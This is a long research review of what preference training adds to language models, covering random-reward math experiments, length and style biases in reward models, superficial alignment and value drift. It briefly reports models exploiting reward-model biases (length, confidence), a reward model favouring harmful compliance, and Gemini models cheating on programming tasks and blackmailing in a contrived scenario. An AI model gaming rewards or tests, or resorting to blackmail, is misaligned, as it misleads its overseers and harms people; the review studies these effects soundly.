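Useless labels produced no improvement in the experiments so far, but some models improve when training rewards their answers to math problems at random.

An automatic check normally gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the check with a coin toss. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

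Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each word. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

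*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned clipping off to test whether it caused the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words during training. These results are strong evidence that clipping did not cause the gains in the paper's experiments.

They suggest instead that strong models benefit because most of the answers rewarded by chance are correct anyway. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, but the training later became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar gain.

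Their mathematical argument is less convincing. If n of G sampled answers are correct, the correct answers receive on average n(G − n)/G fewer units of credit under random rewards than under true rewards. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are correct, so the formula does not distinguish strong models from weak ones. It also measures only the credit lost by using random rewards instead of true ones, so it cannot explain why random rewards would produce any gain.

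The third explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the test problems during pretraining. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards. The training made the correct answers to MATH-500 problems more predictable to the model, even as the text as a whole became less predictable. The researchers traced the recall of memorised answers to particular middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of some neurons there. Llama and OLMo showed no such pattern. On LiveMathBench, which Qwen had not memorised, accuracy rose only marginally, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues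 think the model may simply have learned to set out its solutions better.

This is good evidence that contamination explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot be the full explanation, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also be contaminated but did not benefit. Their improved Llama model does not clearly count against the contamination explanation, because they report signs of contamination in both the models it came from. They also mention a fourth view, from Oertell and colleagues, that the reported gains are artefacts of the algorithm and the evaluation.

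### The checkpoint experiment

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid contamination. They took checkpoints of the model OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its original training, and trained each for 500 steps with either correct or random rewards.

An early checkpoint, saved after training on 34 billion tokens (words and word fragments), gained less than a point of accuracy from either correct or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. OLMo's developers next trained it on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of texts, a stage called mid-training. Shortly after this stage began, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random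 rewards added 26.8 points on average.

The eight runs behind that average varied widely, with four reaching between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounting for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. Random rewards seem to push a model in an arbitrary direction, which at some checkpoints brings out a useful ability. A model that starts at 13.5% also has far more room to rise than to fall, so large changes in arbitrary directions can produce an average gain.

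Mao and colleagues tested whether better sampled answers caused the difference by training the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training checkpoint on identical answers with identical random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
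| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other model from either set of answers. Both models received the same accidental rewards, so this difference suggests that Chen and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. The better answers also helped, so sample quality still matters.

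In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of each training problem with random words. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a later mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random problems had no correct answers, so the model cannot have learned from correct solutions that were rewarded by accident. The instruction apparently led the model to use an approach that training then made more likely.

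These results support the selection account for mathematics. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the ability must have come largely from earlier training. However, the best runs give too high an estimate of what training on random rewards can do by itself, because identifying them requires a test with correct answers.

### What carries over to human feedback

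The mathematics experiments strengthen the case for running a coin-toss control on each new base model and in comparisons between preference datasets, since a model that is ready to improve may improve with almost any reward. Gao and colleagues' result at 50% noise cannot replace this control, because their 770-million-parameter model may have had no hidden ability for random training to bring out. Wu's results cannot replace it either, because Wu trained no policy.

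The size of the gains in mathematics does not carry over to tasks such as giving advice. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a model may fail to give it only because it sets out its work badly or stops too early, so a small change in how it writes its answers can greatly raise accuracy. There may be no comparable change that would turn bad advice about sleep into good advice, although changing the length or format could raise its win rate.

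Random rewards also work differently in the mathematics experiments and in RLHF. In the mathematics experiments, every answer gets a new coin toss, so the same answer may earn 1 one time and 0 the next. A reward model trained on coin-toss labels always gives the same answer the same score once it is trained, so a policy can learn to raise that score, whatever it happens to measure. If longer answers tend to score higher, as Wu's rank correlation suggests, the policy will learn to write longer answers even though the labels never favoured them. An RLHF experiment with random labels therefore needs several reward models trained from different seeds, and a judge that does not reward length.

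## How much of the gain is length, format and tone

In another control, Singhal and colleagues trained models on a reward that depended only on answer length. These models beat their SFT starting points about as often as models trained on a learned reward did. This is the most direct evidence for the surface-feature account, but it is weakened by the finding that, on two of the three datasets, picking longer answers from the SFT model did little or nothing to raise its win rate.

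### A reward for length alone

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, and three datasets of preferences about helpfulness. In WebGPT, annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer when prompted to be helpful and another when prompted to be unhelpful, and the first counted as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

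Ordinary PPO training made answers longer on all three datasets, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models' rewards within each band. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so 2% of the gain was independent of length. The length-independent share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before PPO.

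The 2% figure is based on few comparable answers, because the two models' lengths on WebGPT hardly overlapped. A stronger KL penalty brought the lengths closer and raised the share to 15%, but the total gain was then only a quarter as large. The method also attributes the benefit of useful additions to length. If training leads a model to add a paragraph that properly answers the question, the answer moves to a longer length band, and comparing answers within bands leaves out that paragraph's value.

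For the second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

1 − |length / target − 1|

Answers received the highest reward at a target length of 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, judged 500 answers from each model against the SFT model's answers. The table shows win rates and average lengths.

| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
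|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50%, 100 tokens | 50%, 203 tokens | 50%, 59 tokens |
| PPO with the learned reward | 58%, 230 tokens | 58%, 257 tokens | 63%, 94 tokens |
| PPO with the length reward | 56%, 118 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53%, 167 tokens | 58%, 248 tokens | 51%, 163 tokens |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48%, 141 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

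Each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the learned reward and the length reward may be equally good or differ by several points. Singhal and colleagues compared both models with the SFT model but not with each other, so the two may have beaten it for different reasons.

### What the length reward taught

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated annotators may simply favour long answers. To test this, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest. On Stack, the longest answers won 57% of comparisons, almost as many as either kind of training, so length could explain nearly the whole gain there. On WebGPT, they won only 48%, while the model trained on the length reward won 56% with shorter answers. RLCD shows the same pattern as WebGPT.

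On those two datasets, then, the length reward improved the answers in some way other than making them longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty forced the model to reach the target length with descriptive text, because repetitive padding would have taken it too far from the SFT model. The lower win rates without the penalty support this. But PPO might have improved the answers with almost any reward, just as training with random rewards improved some models at mathematics. The experiment didn't include a run with random rewards, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

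Longer answers can also be better. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a magnet will separate. The SFT model answered paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO with the learned reward, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went through the other options at length. Judges could prefer the second answer because it is right or because it is thorough.

The reward models learned more than length, but only slightly more on WebGPT. Always choosing the longer answer predicts 55.7% of WebGPT labels, and the reward model predicted 61.5%. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, a new reward model reached only 52.6%. On Stack, the same balancing lowered accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. A policy trained with the reward model from the balanced Stack data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter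 than the SFT model's, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. The Stack labels therefore contained a useful signal that did not depend on length.

Even on WebGPT, much of the added length was unnecessary. In another variant, the training data also included pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different question. The resulting policy used 139 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model.

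Length bias was much weaker in the human labels than in the reward model's scores. Longer answers won 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but among answers to the same question, length and reward had a correlation of 0.72. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found a consistent but modest length bias in human preferences, and length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Most of the WebGPT pairs seem to have been hard to learn from. The reward model gave both answers in these pairs nearly the same score, and when it scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one.

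These findings do not apply to every kind of preference. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, and it tended to score shorter answers higher, perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless. PPO with that reward model did not lengthen the answers.

### Gains without added length

A more recent experiment kept length almost constant. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO. They multiplied the reward for each answer by

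1 / (1 + α · length / average length)

where the average covers all the answers that GRPO sampled for the same prompt. Many earlier methods subtract a penalty for length instead, which lets a model raise its reward by writing short, poor answers. With multiplication, an answer that earns almost nothing gains almost nothing from being short.

Li and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers. They corrected only the AlpacaEval scores for length.

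| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6, 1,139 tokens | 40.1, 737 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 tokens | 33.9, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO with length scaling | 85.9, 1,377 tokens | 44.1, 859 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2, 1,171 tokens | 50.2, 778 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 tokens | 53.5, 1,670 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with length scaling | 92.8, 1,178 tokens | 55.8, 765 tokens |

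With length scaling, Qwen3-8B gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto while its answers grew by only seven tokens on average. Without it, the answers doubled in length and the score was slightly lower. This is strong evidence that preference training can raise a model's scores without making its answers longer, and that much of the usual growth in length is unnecessary.

The gain on Arena-Hard-Auto is weaker evidence that the answers became more useful. The same model gained only 5.6 points on AlpacaEval. The length correction can't explain the difference, because the answers stayed about the same length on both benchmarks. The benchmarks use different prompts and baselines, so their points aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues also took their training prompts from Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and Arena-Hard-Auto draws its prompts from the same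 site. The gain may therefore be largest on prompts that resemble the training prompts. The uncorrected judge may also have rewarded formatting or confidence, which the experiment did not hold constant.

Li and colleagues used a reward model from the series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). People and AI systems curated the preference data for that series together, so the reward didn't come from human labels alone. Because the experiment had no run on control labels, it can't show how much the human judgements contributed.

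### When a length penalty moves the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* used the same reward model but subtracted a penalty for every token. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct four times each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty. From no penalty to the strong one, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change.

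Training without the length penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the fall in accuracy and the rise in confidence. The paper concludes that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that shorter answers leave less room for caveats and for working out the facts, which could raise confidence and lower accuracy even if the reward model didn't reward confidence. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have considered the penalty a success.

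Li and colleagues reported neither factual accuracy nor stated confidence for their chat models, so their results don't rule out a similar side effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference learning. None reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another, and none measured the confidence of the trained model's answers.

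### Changing one feature at a time

Length, format and tone usually change together, so researchers have also rewritten answers to change one and keep the rest the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers. Any rewriting can alter an answer in unintended ways, so the model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature, and the study compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

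The reward models preferred the padded answer 60.1% of the time, and their choices often conflicted with the human majority's. Conflicts were more frequent for vagueness and jargon, occurring in more than half the pairs. Across all five features, answers with more of the feature were more likely to win with a reward model (a correlation of 0.36) but slightly less likely to win with people (−0.12). This difference supports the surface-feature account.

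Lists gave a different result. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly did too. A model that learns to use lists may therefore be learning a preference people largely share. This supports the surface-feature account if a taste for lists counts as superficial, and the preference account if it doesn't.

The padding result applies only to rewrites that added words without adding information. In ordinary data, longer answers often contain more information, so people who dislike padding may still choose the longer answer slightly more often than not. The reward models had apparently not learned to distinguish padding from added information. Three language models used as judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness, so a win rate from such a judge may contain the same error as the reward.

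Politeness can also mislead a reward model. When *SteerRM* (2026) added minor politeness markers to the rejected answers in a test set, the accuracy of an earlier Skywork reward model fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. The better answers had not changed, so the added politeness alone made the model score some rejected answers above them.

The labels do not fully determine how much a reward model relies on style. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has easy pairs, in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports these results for three models in its series:

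| Reward model built on | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |

According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), these models share a training pipeline but are built on different language models. The two larger ones are about the same size, yet accuracy drops twice as far for one as for the other. A model that is worse at recognising errors probably has little besides style to judge by. This supports attributing part of the problem to the reward model, and it suggests that the share of the gain due to style in Llama-7B experiments from 2023 is a poor guide to later models.

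*BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from 1,000 pairs of Arena answers in which people voted against the answer that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had learned only to favour length and formatting would get nearly all of these pairs wrong.

### Confident answers hide errors

Style can also mislead annotators. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 texts, mostly from language models, and another to rate the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

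The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, this time told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
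|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 50 or 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates may differ less between styles than the last column suggests. But crowdworkers reported errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

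More labels would not average out such a one-sided mistake. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also strongly correlated, at 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways.

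### Which features predict the labels

All these experiments test a feature that the researchers already suspected mattered. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched for features without choosing them in advance. They converted both answers in each pair into vectors that represent their meaning and subtracted one from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such a vector into a few recurring components, to find 32 ways the answers in a dataset tended to differ. A language model described each component in words. With a logistic regression that held length constant, they estimated how much each component changed an answer's chance of being preferred.

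Only about four features were active in a typical pair, but together the features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The table gives examples from five of the seven datasets. Community Alignment contains answers that a model wrote to reflect diverse values, and the Reddit data records how users voted on comments.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
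|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps | +17 points |
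| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

Even at equal length, format and tone clearly affect the labels, but content does too, including whether an answer is direct and relevant. The method probably understates the effect of content, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code, and the vectors are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

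Preferences also conflict between datasets. Arena voters and Reddit users liked flippant jokes, while HH-RLHF annotators disliked them. HH-RLHF annotators favoured answers that refused unethical requests, but Arena voters penalised refusals more than any other feature. Part of this conflict comes from the task, since some of the HH-RLHF labels compare answers on harmfulness rather than helpfulness. Still, a developer who combines these datasets, as many do, trains on contradictory signals about the same behaviour. This weakens the claim that RLHF teaches preferences people largely share, although the claim may hold for the annotators of a single dataset.

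A feature can predict labels without being the reason for them. Hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the 34-point penalty on sustainability, since three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. In the examples that Movva and colleagues read, sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

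For refusals, the researchers ran an experiment as well as measuring correlation. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, typically those in which one answer refused a toxic request and the other complied. A new reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on the safety questions, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

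Because only the labels changed, this is good evidence that the reward model had learned from the votes themselves to favour compliance with harmful requests. A preference for length or formatting would not explain this, since compliance concerns what an answer does. Movva and colleagues did not train a policy with either reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour remains untested.

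## What preference training adds to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Changing the labels can change what a reward model favours, as Movva and colleagues showed for refusals. But the policy already has knowledge from pretraining and habits from SFT when preference training begins. Experiments that stop after SFT, or that follow a model through each stage, suggest that preference training often adds less than one might expect of the final stage, though the amount depends heavily on the data.

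### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of the selection account, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, pretraining supplies almost all of a model's abilities and alignment only teaches it a format, so a few good examples should be enough to align it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training.

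Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with RLHF), 58% against Google's Bard, and 43% against GPT-4.

These results show that a capable base model needs few examples to become a good assistant, but they don't show what preference training would have added, because the models also differed in size and pretraining. Zhou and colleagues did not test this directly by giving LIMA a round of preference training. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time.

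LIMA was also less reliable on harmful requests. Its training data included 13 examples of partly or fully refusing such requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Measuring adaptation in bytes

Critics have interpreted the hypothesis to mean that a model's performance should peak after training on a few examples, and have rejected it because performance often keeps rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider the original wording too vague to settle the matter. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score.

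In their definition, a task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching a score of δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

where P is a program. The hypothesis then says that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

The program contains whatever adapts the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The researchers used the model itself to compress prompts and examples. A text to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so predictable text takes few bits. Standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length.

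Some of the programs were very short. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% on its own. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo's score to 78.4%. On a test of following precise instructions, the best scores required programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

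Post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, made high scores possible with much shorter programs. The pretrained version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte added little. However, post-training had included the training data for both tests, which could explain part of the change. The program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Because post-training combines SFT with later stages, the experiment can't show how much preference training contributed.

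The result provides little evidence about values, because the tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, which have widely accepted scores that a question about abortion lacks. Program length is also a poor guide to how much a change in values matters. The instruction "Always argue against abortion" is only 29 bytes long, but a model that obeyed it would change its answer to every question on the subject.

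### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge differently, as whatever a model can learn through changes to its last layer alone. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next word. They trained only this layer of the Llama 2 base model to imitate Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with both SFT and RLHF.

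| Measure | Size | Base model | Only last layer changed | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Correct answers on GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Correct answers on GSM8K | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

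Changing the last layer alone reproduced the chat model's refusals but only 58% of its gain in mathematics, averaged over the two model sizes. One reason may be that a refusal depends mostly on how an answer begins. The base and chat models' predictions differed most in about the first ten tokens, and changing the last layer removed nearly all of that difference. A correct answer in mathematics also depends on the calculations that follow. In one example, the altered model set out a shopping problem step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

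A change confined to one layer can still be large, though. The last layer of the 7B model has about 131 million weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B gave neither short programs nor high scores. The experiment also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT, because the chat model had been through both.

When Chen, Perin and colleagues trained the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 66% to 84%. Examples that teach a model to be helpful may also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests.

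### Where a model's stances come from

The most direct evidence on values comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and preference training. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

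SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, barely changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Both shifts matched the most common stance in the dataset. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

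SFT may have passed on these values from earlier models that had acquired them through preference training. Alpaca's answers came from DaVinci003, the RLHF-trained model that LIMA was compared with. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5, another model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. They report "minimal to no value drift". They argue that the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style, so the labels provided little signal for changing the model's stance.

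Only HH-RLHF contains human labels; a language model rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Bhatia and colleagues give detailed figures for standard data only for UltraFeedback. For HH-RLHF, they show stable stances on abortion and say that the other topics followed the same pattern. The evidence that human labels do not change stances is therefore narrower than the general conclusion suggests.

### Widening the gap between the answers

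To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt clearly disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts from the two standard datasets and had another language model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer throughout the other. Since the prompts and answers were identical, any difference between the resulting models must come from the labels or from chance.

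The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The UltraFeedback figures appear to come from the same model.

| Topic | Method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Supporting answer wins: change in support | Opposing answer wins: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +7 | +84 | +90 |
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | +43 | 0 |
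| Immigration | DPO | +2 | +53 | +46 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | +15 | +2 |
| Climate action | DPO | +1 | +44 | +57 |
| Climate action | PPO | +20 | +5 | +4 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +27 | +24 | +2 |

The DPO results are strong evidence for the explanation. Training on UltraFeedback raised support by at most seven points, whereas training on the new data shifted the model's responses by 44 to 90 points towards the side the labels favoured. On abortion, mostly neutral responses became supportive or opposed depending only on the direction of the labels.

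The other two methods fit the explanation less well. SimPO with UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 27 points, slightly more than it did with the new data. PPO moved support for immigration and climate action further with UltraFeedback than with answers that openly disagreed. A wide gap in values was therefore neither necessary for a sizeable change nor always enough to produce one.

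Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the methods' training objectives, citing PPO's KL penalty and the way SimPO largely stops adjusting once the chosen answer leads by a fixed margin. But DPO also has a term that ties it to the starting model, and its learning rate was 20 times higher than that of the other two. They reasonably followed the recommended settings for each method, but the higher learning rate may account for much of DPO's larger effect.

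The effect of PPO also depends on the starting model. When SFT had used Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO on the data favouring opposition raised opposition by 37 points on immigration and 42 on climate action. This is possibly because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and a model that nearly always stays neutral seldom writes an opposing one. The result needs replication, because the paper reports identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models after Alpaca, and one set is probably a copying error.

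### Safety behaviour in Gemini

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that also points to SFT. Researchers applied only SFT to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the public versions, which had also been through all the later training. The SFT-only and public models scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, decisions in ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks.

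The comparison is informative because the models share a pretrained starting point and were trained at a scale that academic experiments can't reach. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Individual answers can also change while average scores stay similar. The later stages include more than training on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't test human labels specifically.

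It is also hard to tell which SFT examples are responsible. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait often fails to remove the trait from the trained model. It covers three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. A model evidently learns more from SFT than the behaviour a filter can recognise in single examples.

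### New kinds of text and less varied answers

Preference training might still offer a benefit over SFT on new kinds of text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of SFT, RLHF and best-of-N selection, found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but produced less varied answers.

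Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the comparison with newer models and methods. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts with human preference labels, then had it summarise news articles. The table shows win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

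| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods like DPO overspecialise, because the gap between the two columns is 32 points for DPO but only four for GRPO. Yet all three methods did about equally well on news. DPO's gap is larger because it did much better on Reddit, which is no disadvantage to someone who wants news summaries. More importantly, each method beat SFT on news by 22 to 24 points, as one would expect from Kirk and colleagues' finding.

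The advantage was much smaller with OLMo-3-7B, where PPO and GRPO beat SFT on news by only about three and four points. The advantage also depended on the task. When the researchers trained Llama on Reddit answers about engineering and tested it on questions about cooking, neither SFT nor DPO had a measurable benefit. The base model won 61.4% of comparisons, SFT won 60.1%, and DPO won 61.5%.

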